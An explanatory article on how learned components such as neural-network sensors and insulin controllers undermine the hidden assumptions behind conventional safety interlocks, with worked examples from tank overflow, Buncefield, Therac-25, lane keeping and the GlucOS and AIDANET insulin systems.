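# Hidden assumptions in conventional safety interlocks that learned components break

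## What a safety interlock is and what its safety argument assumes

A safety interlock is a simple automatic guard that stops a machine, or keeps it from starting, unless stated conditions hold. For example, a microwave oven will not heat with its door open, and a lift will not move until its doors have shut. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers' *CCPS Process Safety Glossary* defines an interlock as a protective response to a process condition that is outside its limits. Engineers first built interlocks from levers and bolts, then from switches and relays, and now often write them in software.

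Many machines guarded by interlocks now contain learned components, such as a neural network that finds pedestrians in camera images. Engineers fit the behaviour of these components to data instead of writing it as rules. The case for trusting an interlock rests on assumptions about its sensors, the machine it guards and the surroundings. These assumptions held so routinely for float switches and hand-written controllers that engineers seldom had to state them, but they often fail for learned components.

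An interlock trips when it acts, and a false trip is a trip when no hazard is present. A demand is an event in which the interlock has to act to prevent harm. A guard on a well-run machine may go years without one. The fallback is whatever the system does after a trip, such as stopping, switching to a simpler controller or handing over to a person.

A guard's safety function is the job it has to do. The International Electrotechnical Commission gives an example in its basic guide to the functional-safety standard IEC 61508 (IEC, 2004). A machine has a rotating blade under a hinged cover, which workers lift to clean the blade. When the cover rises 5 mm or more, the safety function cuts power to the motor and brakes the blade to a stop within one second. That function covers everything needed to stop the blade, from the switch on the cover through the circuit to the motor and brake.

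Engineers grade how dependably the guard must do this by safety integrity level, from 1 (lowest) to 4. The blade cover in the guide needs level 2. For a guard that seldom has to act, Lundteigen and Rausand's *Concepts and Requirements* translates level 2 as fewer than one failure in a hundred demands. Each level up is ten times stricter, so level 4 means fewer than one in ten thousand. Adapting the standard, Lundteigen and Rausand define safety integrity as the probability that the guard performs its function "under all the stated conditions", so the figure does not apply outside those conditions.

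The failure rates attached to the levels also cover only random hardware failures. *Failures and Failure Classification*, by Lundteigen and Rausand, quotes the standard's definition of these as failures that occur at a random time through some process of degradation. Springs weaken and contacts corrode, for example. Engineers can count such failures, estimate a rate and fit a spare. A systematic failure follows deterministically from a cause such as a mistaken specification or a programming error. According to the entry *systematic failure* (2014) in Electropedia, the IEC's online vocabulary, only a change to the design, manufacturing process, procedures or similar factors can eliminate such a failure. A replacement or spare of the same design has the same fault. The levels address these faults by prescribing methods of specifying, coding and testing.

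A trained network does not wear out, so its mistakes are systematic failures. Its developers still report them as error rates, which look much like the failure rates of worn springs, so engineers may be tempted to put them into the same formulas.

### A tank that must not overflow

A storage tank is 10 m tall, and incoming liquid raises its level by 0.1 m a minute. A sensor measures the level to within 0.1 m. When the reading reaches a chosen trip point, the interlock closes the inlet valve, which takes 30 seconds. How high can the trip point be without the tank overflowing?

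Assume the worst on every count. The sensor reads 0.1 m low, so by the time it reports the trip point T, the liquid already stands at T + 0.1. The level goes on climbing while the valve closes. Half a minute at 0.1 m a minute adds 0.05 m, if one counts the flow as undiminished until the valve has shut. The tank does not overflow as long as

T + 0.1 + 0.05 ≤ 10,

which puts the trip point no higher than 9.85 m. For a tank of height H, a largest sensor error e, a fill rate r and a closing time t, the rule is T ≤ H − e − r·t.

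Every value on the right-hand side must be a limit, not a typical value. If the fill rate doubles to 0.2 m a minute and nobody moves the trip point, the level can reach 9.85 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 10.05 m, and the tank can overflow even though every part of the interlock is working. If the valve sometimes needs two minutes to close, the level can reach 10.15 m even at the original fill rate. The margin also reduces how far operators can fill the tank. When the sensor reads 0.1 m high, the interlock trips at a true level of 9.75 m, so operators have to stop filling below that to avoid needless trips.

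The calculation also depends on assumptions that do not appear in it. It assumes that the valve closes, that liquid has no other way in, that the surface is flat enough for one sensor to represent the whole tank, and that shutting the inlet does no harm further up the pipe.

British guidance for fuel depots, *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, does the same calculation for a real tank. The tank is 20 m tall, holds 10,000 cubic metres and takes in up to 1,200 cubic metres an hour. The guidance allows two minutes between the trip and the end of the flow, including time for staff to close a second valve if the first does not respond. In two minutes, 40 cubic metres flow in and raise the level by 8 cm, so the trip point is 19.92 m. The guidance treats this as a bare minimum and says that surges during filling and thermal expansion may require a larger margin. The calculation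 does not allow for sensor error. If the gauge read 10 cm low, the tank would overflow before the interlock tripped.

The Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, the British regulators' account of the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot north of London, describes how a petrol tank overflowed even though it had a level gauge and a separate high-level switch. No machine learning was involved. Shortly after three in the morning the gauge stuck, and the control-room screen kept showing a constant, believable level while the tank filled. The separate switch should have closed the valves, but it needed a padlock to hold its test lever in the working position. The installers had left the padlock off, apparently because they thought it was an anti-tamper device. More than 250,000 litres escaped before the vapour exploded, injuring over 40 people. The stuck gauge might look like a random fault,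 although it had been sticking on and off since a service that August. The missing padlock was a systematic fault, because a new switch installed with the same misunderstanding would also have failed.

### The argument as seven premises

The claim that the interlock keeps the tank from overflowing depends on at least these premises. Functional-safety standards build several of them into their requirements.

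1. Inputs have bounds, and the designer knows their largest error. The level lies between 0 and 10 m, and the reading never strays more than 0.1 m from it. An average will not serve here. A sensor that is usually right to the centimetre and now and then reads a metre low has an excellent average and will flood the yard.

2. The designer can list all the cases. These include the operating situations and the ways each part can break. IEC has a class for systems where this is fully possible, "low complexity" systems, in which every component has well-defined failure modes and engineers can work out completely how the whole behaves under a fault. Its example is a few limit switches that cut power to a motor. For most programmable electronics the guide concedes that nobody can in practice determine every failure mode or test every behaviour, so this premise was under strain long before neural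 networks.

3. The same input gives the same output, within a known time. If the response varied from one occasion to the next, a passed test would say little about the next demand. And without an upper limit on the delay, the term r·t has no value.

4. Safeguards fail independently. Two guards that each fail once in a hundred demands will both fail once in ten thousand, provided that one failure has nothing to do with the other. A common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several safeguards at once, wipes out that gain. Rausand, in *System Reliability Theory*, counts a layer of protection as independent only if someone can demonstrate that no potential exists for a common-cause failure with any other layer in the safety claim. The fuel-storage guidance applies a similar test to alarms: where an alarm shares its sensor, its display, its operator or its valve with another layer, the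 simplest course is to claim no risk reduction for it. The Buncefield tank had three alarms at rising levels, all of which took their reading from the one gauge that stuck.

5. Demands are rare. For a guard that seldom acts, the expected rate of accidents is roughly the rate of demands times the chance of failure on each. With one demand in ten years and one failure in a hundred demands, the tank overflows about once in a thousand years. With one demand a week, the same hardware lets it overflow about every two years. This is why *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* puts an ordinary high-level alarm 20 cm below the trip point. A main purpose of that alarm is to keep the level from ever reaching the interlock.

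6. A safe fallback exists. With the inlet shut, the liquid sits in the tank and the operators can take all afternoon to find out what went wrong. A stopped blade is similarly harmless. The premise is so easy to satisfy in a plant built around shutting down that it can escape notice altogether.

7. The interlock observes the hazard itself. The liquid overflows because of its level, and the sensor measures level. A guard that instead counted how long the pump had been running would be watching a stand-in, which goes wrong as soon as somebody starts with a half-full tank.

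The sensor's error and the closing time appear as numbers in the calculation, so anyone who checks it will ask where they came from. Most of the other premises don't appear in it. An engineer can replace a part, redo the calculation correctly and get 9.85 m again without noticing that one of those premises is no longer true.

### Therac-25

The best-documented case of this is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that could treat patients either with a beam of electrons or with X-rays, which it made from a much stronger electron beam. Between June 1985 and January 1987 it gave six patients massive overdoses, some of them fatal. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits and regulators' files. The earlier Therac-20 had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada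 Limited (AECL), decided not to duplicate all of these in the Therac-25 and relied more on software instead.

In the two accidents at Tyler, Texas, the operator typed "x" for X-ray by mistake, then moved the cursor back up and changed it to "e" for electron. One of the software's concurrent tasks had already read the "x" and was setting the magnets for X-rays, which took about eight seconds. It did not read the entry again. Another task read the correction and turned the turntable, which carries the parts that spread or convert the beam, to the electron position. This left the beam on X-ray settings with the turntable in the electron position, and as far as Leveson and Turner could tell, the software did not check for the mismatch.

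Almost none of the seven premises held here. The overdose depended on how fast the operator typed, so AECL's engineers ran the machine for a day after the first accident and could not reproduce the fault. The dose sensors were ion chambers with a limited range, and they saturated under the concentrated beam and read low. The display showed 6 units delivered of the 202 the operator had requested. The patient had been prescribed 180 rads and had received an estimated 16,500 to 25,000. The machine did stop, but only in a "treatment pause", which the operator could end with a single key. She was used to frequent harmless stops and pressed it, and the beam came on again.

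The list of cases was also incomplete. AECL's 1983 safety analysis explicitly excluded remaining software errors and attributed computer faults to hardware failures and random noise. It gave the event "computer selects wrong energy" a probability of one in a hundred billion, without justification. After an accident at Hamilton, Ontario, AECL blamed a small switch that reported the turntable's position, modified it, and told users that the hazard rate had improved by at least five orders of magnitude. The Tyler overdoses happened the following spring. Leveson and Turner object that such analyses leave out factors that are hard to quantify, which may matter more than everything the analyses include.

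The Therac-20 contained the same software error as the Therac-25. A physicist at the University of Chicago had noticed that fuses and breakers on his Therac-20 tripped, sometimes three times a week, whenever a new class of students started typing unusual corrections into it. He traced the trips to the bug that had killed patients in Tyler. On his machine, hardware circuits prevented the beam from turning on, so the bug was only a nuisance. The two machines differed in other ways, so this comparison is not a controlled experiment, but it is about as close to one as accident history offers.

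Leveson and Turner conclude that designers should treat all of a machine's software as a single component and never give it sole responsibility for safety. They also advise against removing standard hardware interlocks when adding computer control. AECL's eventual repairs included a hardware circuit that detects an unsafe level of radiation and halts the beam after one pulse. Such a circuit measures the hazard directly, so it does not depend on knowing which bug caused it. Thirty years later, however, Leveson observed in *The Therac-25* that where machines still have hardware backups, software often controls them.

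### Two places where a learned component can enter

The Therac-25's software was a set of written rules that a patient physicist could eventually analyze, but a learned component has no such rules to inspect. As the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) explains, developers train a neural network by adjusting millions or billions of numbers to reduce its errors on a set of examples, and even a perfect score on those examples guarantees nothing about its performance on new ones. The textbook chapter *Safety* adds that learned models lack a meaningful functional specification, so it may not be possible to say what a correct output would be.

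According to the same National Academies study, deep learning has given safety-critical machines richer perception and better controllers. Perception and control occupy quite different positions relative to an interlock.

In the perception case, which one can call learned input, the model supplies what the interlock reads. Suppose the tank's owner replaces the level sensor with a camera and a network that estimates the level from the picture. The interlock still closes the valve at 9.85 m, but the 0.1 m error limit no longer has a basis. For a float gauge, that limit came from the physics of the device and the maker's calibration. For the network, the owner has a test result, perhaps that 99.9 per cent of estimates on ten thousand pictures fell within 0.1 m. That result sets no limit on the error in other pictures, such as those taken when frost covers the lens or a contractor has left a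 ladder against the sight glass. The National Academies state that nobody can trust a learned model on inputs outside the coverage of its training data, and add that existing methods have difficulty telling whether a given input is inside it. Learned input therefore first undermines the assumptions that the error is known and that the list of cases is complete. It can also replace a direct measurement with an inference from appearances.

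In the controller case, or learned command, a model operates the machine and the interlock keeps its old sensor. Here the float gauge stays, and a trained controller decides when to open the inlet and how fast to fill. This arrangement is less worrying because the interlock does not depend on the controller being right. *Safety* borrows an example from Leveson: thicker walls make a gas tank less likely to burst, but when it does burst, it does so at a higher pressure and more violently, whereas a relief valve can make even a thin-walled tank safe. The chapter therefore recommends controls outside the model that prevent unsafe actions. A plain interlock is the simplest of these, and the software guards known as shields are more elaborate.

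Even so, the new controller can invalidate the safety argument without changing the interlock. If the designer's fill rate of 0.1 m a minute is only the fastest that the old controller ever filled the tank, rather than the most that the pipe can physically carry, the learned controller may fill it faster, and the trip point would then be too high. A controller rewarded for keeping the tank full may also hold the level just under 9.85 m, which could increase demands on the interlock from one every ten years to one every week. Closing the valve may also no longer be harmless if it happens during a manoeuvre that the old controller never attempted.

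The same learned component can also occupy both positions. If one network estimates the level for both the controller and the interlock, and it misreads a single image as showing room in the tank, the controller keeps filling and the interlock does not trip. One error defeats both safeguards, although the drawings still show two, just as they showed three alarms at Buncefield.

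## Values that are in range and still wrong

Suppose the tank's owner has replaced the float gauge with a camera and a neural network, and wants to keep the safety argument valid by testing every estimate before the interlock acts on it. Engineers already test ordinary sensor readings, mostly in three ways. A range check rejects a value that the quantity cannot take. A rate-of-change limit rejects a value too far from the previous one. A plausibility check compares the value with other information, such as a second sensor's reading or a calculation of the expected reading.

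Ordinary sensors tend to break in ways that these tests can catch. Many industrial gauges send 4 milliamps for an empty tank and 20 for a full one, so a cut cable, which carries no current, reads as less than empty and fails the range check. A loose connection may make the reading jump from 6 m to 9 m and back within a second. Both levels are possible, but a tank filling at 0.1 m a minute cannot gain 3 m that fast, so the rate limit catches the fault. A gauge stuck at 6 m passes both tests, but a plausibility check finds the fault because the level should rise 1 m in ten minutes of filling. The gauge at Buncefield stuck in this way, and a comparison with the flow of petrol into the tank could have exposed the fault.

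### Why a model's errors pass

A neural network produces believable values even when it is wrong, whereas a cut sensor cable cannot produce a believable reading such as 6.3 m. For example, a network that estimates how far a car is from the centre of its lane multiplies and adds the pixel values of a camera image to get one number. It outputs a number whether the image shows a motorway, the inside of a car wash or nothing at all.

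Designers may also build the permitted range into the model. In *A safe-enhanced fully closed-loop artificial pancreas controller based on deep reinforcement learning*, Zhao, Chaw and colleagues (2025) trained a network to control insulin doses by drawing each one from a probability distribution with fixed lower and upper limits. The limits are a sensible precaution with a drug, but a range check with the same limits, placed after the model, can never trigger, so the lack of an alarm is no evidence that the dose is right.

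Smoothing can do the same to a rate limit. Suppose the lane estimate suddenly jumps by 0.8 m because the network has picked up the wrong line. A limit of 0.05 m per frame is meant to catch such jumps, and it would catch this one at once in the raw estimate. But camera estimates are jittery, so the designer may smooth them, say by moving the reported position only 5 per cent of the way towards the network's latest estimate in each frame. The largest step is then 0.04 m, which is within the limit. After 40 frames the reported position is 0.7 m wrong, and the rate limit has not tripped.

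The error also has no known limit on inputs unlike the training data (out-of-distribution inputs). Dietterich (2025), in *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems*, warns that it can be arbitrarily large if a system in service mostly meets situations that the training data covered poorly. Conventional software testing is little help here, because a network can give a wrong answer even when the program that runs it is flawless. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, observes that the usual methods look for faults such as division by zero and are ill suited to errors that come from missing training data or a changed environment.

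An average error rate does not solve this problem, because it depends on the mix of inputs. Burton's criterion for acceptable safety requires a minimum probability that the output meets its requirements, with each input weighted by how often it occurs in service. He adds that nobody can fully characterise those weights for something as complex as driving. Suppose a test uses 1,000 images, 990 in ordinary daylight and 10 with a low sun. The network fails on five of the low-sun images and none of the others, so its failure rate is 0.5 per cent. On an evening drive with a low sun in half the images, it would fail on about 25 per cent of all images.

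### A lane estimate that drifts

A car is driving along the middle of its lane. Its network estimates the car's position 20 times a second, and two checks screen each estimate. One rejects any position more than 1.5 m from the centre, and the other rejects any change of more than 0.05 m from one frame to the next. Then something, perhaps a seam of tar at a slight angle to the real lane marking, makes the estimate drift by 0.02 m a frame. After two seconds, or 40 frames, the estimate is 40 × 0.02 = 0.8 m wrong, but neither check has fired because the position and every change are well within the limits. Errors like this persist from frame to frame, so averaging over a few more frames does not remove them.

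The range check may never fire. If the car kept going straight, the estimate would pass 1.5 m after 3.75 seconds and trigger the check, but a lane-keeping system steers to bring the reported position back to zero. As the estimate drifts to the right, the car moves to the left, and the reported position stays close to zero. The whole error ends up in the car's true position, which neither check measures. In a lane 3.5 m wide, a car 1.8 m wide has 0.85 m to spare on each side, so after two seconds of drift it is almost on the line.

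A rate limit strict enough to stop the drift would also trip during ordinary lane changes. A drift of 0.02 m a frame looks the same as a car moving sideways at 0.4 m a second, and a lane change that covers 3.5 m in five seconds averages 0.7 m a second. A limit of L per frame lets an error grow to n × L over n frames. With L at 0.05 m, the error can reach 2 m in two seconds, which is more than the space the car has.

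A plausibility check that compares the estimate with the car's gyroscope does better, but it also needs to know the shape of the road. At 30 m a second, a car moving sideways at 0.4 m a second points 0.4/30 = 0.013 radians, or about three-quarters of a degree, away from the direction of the lane. The gyroscope measures turning, so if the estimate moves sideways and the car has not turned, either the estimate is wrong or the road has turned. A car that drives straight on where the lane bends with a radius of 2,250 m is also 0.8 m off centre after 60 m. If the check gets the shape of the road from the same camera and network as the estimate, both can fail together. A map, or a sensor that works on a different principle, would make the comparison useful again.

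### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

Since tests on the output reveal so little, developers often test the input instead. Burton lists suppressing outputs for out-of-distribution inputs among the common safeguards for learned components. A typical detector compares the network's internal values for the current image with those for its training images and scores how far apart they are. If the score passes a threshold, the system discards the estimate and goes to its fallback. A confidence threshold works similarly, except that the score is the model's own estimate of the probability that its answer is right.

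An engineer can derive a trip point from the height of a tank. A detector's threshold has no such physical basis, so designers set it by weighing misses against false trips. At 20 frames a second, a detector that wrongly rejects one good frame in a thousand will trip falsely every 50 seconds. A car that slowed down or alerted its driver every time would be unusable, so designers are under strong pressure to loosen the threshold. Each time they do, more unfamiliar inputs get through.

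Even accurate confidence scores let some wrong answers through. Burton asks that confidence match the actual frequency of errors, so that of all objects detected with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 per cent are real. If a model meets this requirement perfectly and the system accepts only answers with a confidence of 0.99, one in a hundred accepted answers is still wrong. At 20 frames a second, that means an error every five seconds on average. Developers can also verify the match only on data they have. On an unfamiliar road, the confidence score is no more guaranteed to be right than the position estimate, because the same network produces both.

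Dietterich, who has worked on anomaly detection himself, credits deep learning and large vision models with major improvements in detecting anomalies in images and calls the methods mature. He also states that no method can guarantee to detect all novelty. A miss rate from a test therefore applies only to the kinds of novelty in that test. A detector tested on snow, fog and upside-down lorries may miss other kinds of novelty at a different rate. Relying on the test result still requires the old assumption that somebody can list the cases in advance.

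Trained detectors can miss even familiar events. *Enabling fully automated insulin delivery through meal detection and size estimation* (Mosquera-Lopez, Wilson and colleagues, 2023) describes a network that infers from glucose readings when a person with diabetes has eaten. It detected 83.3 per cent of meals, taking 25.9 minutes on average, and 16.6 per cent of its detections were false. Meals happen several times a day, and developers can collect as many examples as they like. There are no examples of an event that has never happened before, so it would be optimistic to expect a novelty detector to do better without strong evidence.

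Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would miss some of the network's errors and flag some of its correct readings. The network can misread the road with the tar seam even if that road looks ordinary, and it can read a strange-looking road correctly. The detector measures unfamiliarity as a stand-in for error, much as a pump's running hours are a stand-in for the level in the tank.

Dietterich proposes a way to obtain something closer to a real bound, at least between known points. Take two neighbouring training examples, x₁ and x₂, and consider the inputs on the straight line between them. If the network f is well behaved, its output there should stay close to a straight line as well. The quantity to bound is the largest value, for any α between 0 and 1, of

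| f(αx₁ + (1 − α)x₂) − [αf(x₁) + (1 − α)f(x₂)] |.

If the bound is small, the network's output has no sudden spike between the two training examples. A tank owner could use this to rule out, for example, a one-metre jump in the estimate between two pictures showing levels of 6.0 and 6.1 m. Dietterich warns that existing methods of computing the bound may not scale to large networks. The bound also covers only the gaps between training examples, and an image with a ladder against the sight glass may not lie between any two of them. Developers therefore still have to collect data deliberately for every situation the system will face.

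He also suggests counting anomalies and near misses in service, as evidence of new kinds of failure before anyone gets hurt. Range checks are a poor way to count near misses. In his example, a car must keep at least 2 m from pedestrians. A pedestrian sees the car coming and jumps out of the way, so the car records a distance of more than 2 m and no problem. The measurement was both correct and in range. To detect the near miss, the software has to work out that the car would have broken the rule if the pedestrian had stood still.

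### Limits on each action and limits on accumulated effect

If nobody can bound the error in each value, it may still be possible to bound the harm from a series of wrong values by limiting their accumulated effect. The rate limit on the lane estimate applies to each step separately, so it did not stop the car from leaving its lane through many small steps that all complied.

Insulin shows the difference. People with type 1 diabetes make no insulin and have to inject it. In an automated system, a sensor under the skin (a continuous glucose monitor) reports the glucose level every few minutes, and a controller adjusts an insulin pump. The aim is to keep glucose between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dl), and researchers judge controllers by time in range, the percentage of time glucose stays between those values. Too little insulin does damage over days or years, but too much causes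 hypoglycaemia, or low glucose, which can kill within hours, and nobody can remove insulin from the body once the pump has delivered it.

According to Al-Dhaleai, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery*, rapid-acting insulin begins to work after 10 to 15 minutes and peaks after one to two hours, and the monitor's reading lags behind blood glucose. A controller can therefore keep adding modest doses for an hour before the first has its full effect.

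Suppose a person needs 1 unit of background insulin an hour, and the pump has a limit of 3 units an hour. A faulty controller that runs at this limit for six hours delivers 18 units instead of 6. The 12 extra units could be fatal, even though every command was within the limit. Lowering the limit to 1 unit an hour would prevent this, but the controller could then no longer deliver the extra insulin needed for a meal.

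The controller by Zhao and colleagues has a more refined safeguard, a separate safety module that adjusts every dose according to the current glucose level and its trend. In a simulator, the controller kept glucose in range for a median of 87.45 per cent of the time and avoided severe hypoglycaemia altogether, which is a good result for a system that doesn't need to be told about meals. Still, the controller sets its doses from the last hour of glucose readings alone. Those readings and the trend hardly reflect insulin that has entered the body but has barely started to work.

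### How GlucOS caps the difference between two models

*GlucOS* (Venugopalan, Vijayanand and colleagues, 2024) describes a system from the University of California, Davis, that tracks that insulin. It is designed to let people use any neural network, even a malicious one, without a dangerous overdose. The design starts from the observation that all correct dosing methods must deliver the same amount of insulin over a long enough period, because food determines how much the body needs. A clever controller can dose earlier than a simple one, before a meal has raised glucose, but its total should not differ for long.

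A small trusted program, the BioKernel, runs the following steps every five minutes.

1. It receives a new glucose reading and collects the recent history of readings and doses.
2. A neural network that tries to anticipate meals calculates an insulin rate for the next 30 minutes.
3. A simple controller calculates another rate, using only what the monitor and the pump have recorded. It works out how much insulin the person needs at the present glucose level and allows for earlier doses that are still active.
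4. The BioKernel looks back over the past three hours and adds up how much of the insulin delivered was due to the network and not to the simple controller.
5. If the total is within the cap, the pump follows the network. If the network has used up its allowance, the BioKernel cuts the rate to what the cap permits.

The cap is three hours' worth of background insulin. If b is the background rate, the rule is roughly

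(insulin delivered in the past 3 hours) − (insulin the simple controller would have delivered) ≤ 3b.

This number comes from physiology. The liver keeps releasing glucose even when a person eats nothing, and the body needs the background insulin to absorb it. If the network doses for a meal that never comes, the body's own glucose production will use up the extra insulin over the next three hours. In the example above, where b is 1 unit an hour, the faulty controller reaches the cap within 90 minutes, after delivering 3 extra units, whereas the limit on each dose allowed 12.

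Doses more than three hours old drop out of the sum, so the network could then deliver another overdose. The simple controller largely prevents this because it takes active insulin into account. When there is already too much, it calculates a rate of zero, and the rule then limits the pump to 3b in any three hours, which is no more than the ordinary background supply. The extra insulin therefore cannot build up from one period to the next, as long as the simple controller has the right information.

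The system uses a neural network so that it can act before glucose moves. The simple controller, a standard type called PID, responds to how far glucose is from its target, how long it has been off target and how fast it is moving, so it can react only after glucose has moved. Al-Dhaleai and colleagues describe a randomised trial in which a controller that forecasts glucose with a mathematical model achieved 74.4 per cent time in range, against 63.7 per cent for PID. The ability to act early is worth having, and the cap limits the harm it can do.

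### What the tests of GlucOS found

Venugopalan and colleagues tested the cap on 21 simulated patients. They measured average time in range with the simple controller alone, the network alone, and the network with the cap.

| Controller | Adults | Adolescents | Children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple controller alone | 88.25% | 81.98% | 77.31% |
| Network alone | 93.49% | 85.23% | 86.6% |
| Network with cap | 92.88% | 82.38% | 85.42% |

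The cap removed most of the network's benefit for adolescents but reduced performance only slightly for adults and children, a difference that is not visible in the average across all groups. Among adolescents, the network alone gained 3.25 percentage points over the simple controller, and adding the cap removed 2.85 of those points.

The researchers then multiplied the network's doses by ten. Without the cap, average time in range fell from 88.44 per cent to zero, and the simulated patients spent all their time in hypoglycaemia, which would probably have killed real people. With the cap, time in range was 78.22 per cent, above the 70 per cent that the American Diabetes Association recommends but below the 82.48 per cent that the simple controller averaged without the network.

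A tenfold overdose is the worst attack on a system without a cap, but probably not on a system with one, because it reaches the cap almost immediately. A subtler program could stay under the cap and deliver the insulin at the worst moment, for example just before exercise, which lets the body absorb glucose without needing insulin. Venugopalan and colleagues acknowledge that subtle attacks are possible and say that they tested extreme ones because these do the most harm. The cap still limits how much insulin a subtle attack can deliver, but the tenfold test does not measure how much harm that amount can do at a bad moment.

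There is much less evidence from real people. Seven people took part, but six were students who used only the system's alerts for low glucose and dosed their insulin by other means. Their average time in hypoglycaemia fell from 2.7 to 1.6 per cent over two months, which is encouraging for the alerts but doesn't test the cap. One person used the full system from November 2023, and the researchers report some running averages over eleven months of that use. For the first two months, the simple controller set the doses. The comparison with the network uses one week of data, from 31 January to 6 February 2024, when time in range rose from 96.3 to 97.2 per cent and time in hypoglycaemia fell from 0.67 per cent to zero. A change of that size in one person over one week could easily be due to chance.

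During that week, the two models calculated the same rate 33.0 per cent of the time, the pump followed the network 39.9 per cent of the time, and it followed the simple controller for the remaining 27.1 per cent. The cap was therefore part of everyday control in this case rather than a rarely used backstop.

GlucOS also checks the body's response to insulin. The BioKernel calculates how much glucose should change given the insulin delivered, and compares this with the monitor's readings. If glucose falls at least 30 mg/dl an hour faster than expected, the system stops insulin delivery. If the mismatch lasts more than two hours, it alerts the user, who then has to dose by hand. Unlike the cap, this plausibility check covers a body that has become more sensitive to insulin than the models assume. In 90 days of the one user's data, the condition occurred about 1,600 times, or 9.0 per cent of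 the time. The longest episode lasted 65 minutes, so the system never had to hand dosing over to the user. The researchers went through one week with the user and found that exercise explained all five episodes of half an hour or more.

A further check deals with commands that are valid but still wrong. The driver, a program that translates doses into signals for the pump, might send a command for 3 units twice. Each command is normal, but the person receives 6 units. GlucOS therefore checks every message sent to the pump against the doses the BioKernel ordered. The researchers tested this by attaching a pump to a stuffed animal and altering the driver to add, drop and change commands. The check caught every manipulation.

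### The sensor that GlucOS trusts

All of this depends on the glucose monitor. Venugopalan and colleagues assume that nobody has tampered with it and that its readings arrive intact. They also proved mathematically that key parts of their software are correct, and in doing so found nine bugs, all outside the core algorithms, in places such as the user settings. The proof distinguishes true glucose from measured glucose, and it holds as long as the monitor's error stays within the manufacturer's stated limits. GlucOS therefore still needs the tank's first premise, a sensor with a known largest error, and removes that requirement only for the neural network.

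Suppose the monitor reads 60 mg/dl too high and the system aims for 100. When the reading falls to 100, the person's true glucose is 40, well into dangerous hypoglycaemia. The cap does not prevent this because it limits only the difference between two models, and both use the same false reading, so both doses are too high. The check on the body's response looks for an unexpectedly fast fall, but a constant error of 60 does not change the speed of the fall. The low-glucose alert extrapolates from the last 20 minutes of the same readings, so all the layers of protection fail together. Only a separate measurement, such as a finger-prick blood test, or the person's own symptoms would reveal the error. More elaborate shields have the same weakness when their measurements are wrong.

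The assumption may be reasonable for an insulin system, since manufacturers test glucose monitors on patients and publish their accuracy. The design would be much harder to defend if the sensor were a learned component. In a car, capping the difference between two steering programs adds little safety if both get their lane position from the same network.

### Neural networks that imitate an established controller

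Researchers at the University of Virginia use neural networks more conservatively in insulin control. They trained a network to reproduce the doses chosen by their established controller, which forecasts glucose with a mathematical model and searches for the best dose. They did this mainly because a network needs far less computing power and could run inside a pump. *Adding AI to Artificial Pancreas Enhances Efficiency, Study Finds* (2024) describes a trial in which 15 adults used each version for 20 hours in a hotel. The network kept their glucose in range 86 per cent of the time, and the original controller 87 per cent.

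*Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a review of seven randomised trials by Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues (2026), gives the exact figures as 86.08 and 87.25 per cent, with a difference of 0.63 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Time below 70 mg/dl was 1.88 per cent with the network and 1.79 per cent with the original. The researchers had trained the network on about 4.5 million simulated days of the original controller's operation. They also ran both programs in the background on identical inputs, and the doses differed by an average of 0.031 units an hour. The network took 1.4 milliseconds for each dose, compared with 8.3 for the original.

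The comparison of doses is probably the most informative part. When a network imitates an existing controller, the right answer is whatever that controller would have done. A developer can compute this for as many inputs as time allows, including unusual ones that no patient has yet produced, whereas checking a network's estimate of lane position on a new image requires measuring the road. Being able to compute the right answers greatly reduces the problem of sparse training data. However, an average difference of 0.031 units an hour is still not a limit on the largest difference, which a safety argument requires.

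A later version of the network runs AIDANET, a system that needs no information about meals. The network takes up 11 kilobytes, compared with about 3,500 for its predecessor. Rodrigues and colleagues report that 99 per cent of its dose commands were within 0.0317 units of the original algorithm's, and that none deviated when glucose was below 70 mg/dl. The second finding is reassuring because an overdose would do the most harm at those levels. At other glucose levels, the 99 per cent figure again does not limit how far the remaining commands may deviate. If the pump receives a command every five minutes, there would be about three of these a day.

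In the trial of this version, *Miniaturized Neural Networks for Deploying Fully Closed Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* (2025), six adults spent a week on AIDANET and a week on their usual treatment. Time in range was 66.4 per cent with AIDANET and 63.3 per cent with usual care. Time below 70 mg/dl was 1.6 per cent against 0.9 per cent, which the researchers considered acceptable. With six people and large differences between them, neither comparison means much. The trial did not compare AIDANET with the controller that the network imitates, so it cannot show whether the network performs worse than that controller. The 15-person trial made that comparison, but it was too small to establish formally that the network is no worse.

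The trials are even weaker evidence about rare dangers. When no accident occurs in n hours, the true accident rate could still be as high as about 3/n per hour, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Fifteen people used the network for 20 hours each, a total of 300 hours. A trial of that size without a serious event cannot rule out one every 100 hours of use, or about one every four days. The six adults spent 42 person-days on AIDANET without a serious adverse event, which is consistent with a rate of up to one every two weeks. Nobody believes the real rates are anywhere near that high, but the reasons come from the behaviour of the original controller and the comparison of doses, and hardly at all from the trials. As feasibility studies, the trials do show that the system works on real bodies with real pumps and monitors, under supervision, over a day or a week.

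A larger trial has since strengthened the case for the treatment. In *AI-Based Fully Closed Loop (FCL) Achieves Improved Glycemia vs. Hybrid Closed Loop*, Forlenza, Moscoso-Vasquez and colleagues followed 34 adults and adolescents who used AIDANET for five days in a hotel and seven at home. Their average glucose was 163.8 mg/dl, compared with 177.9 on their usual automated systems, which rely on users to report meals. Time below range was no worse by the trial's criterion. This is good evidence that people can do without counting carbohydrates, but the trial again compared AIDANET with usual care, so it does not separate the network's effect from that of the control method it copies.

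Tundra Space's *Effectiveness of Artificial-Intelligence (AI) Bolus Priming* lists a 50-person trial, planned for May 2026 to April 2027, that adds doses to AIDANET based on each person's learned meal patterns. There is no established controller to copy for those doses, so developers cannot find errors by running two programs side by side. If someone skips lunch, a lunchtime dose will be wrong even though its size and timing are normal. To protect against this, the system has to limit how much insulin such predictions can add before a meal shows up in the glucose readings.

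## Fixed lists of categories and cases

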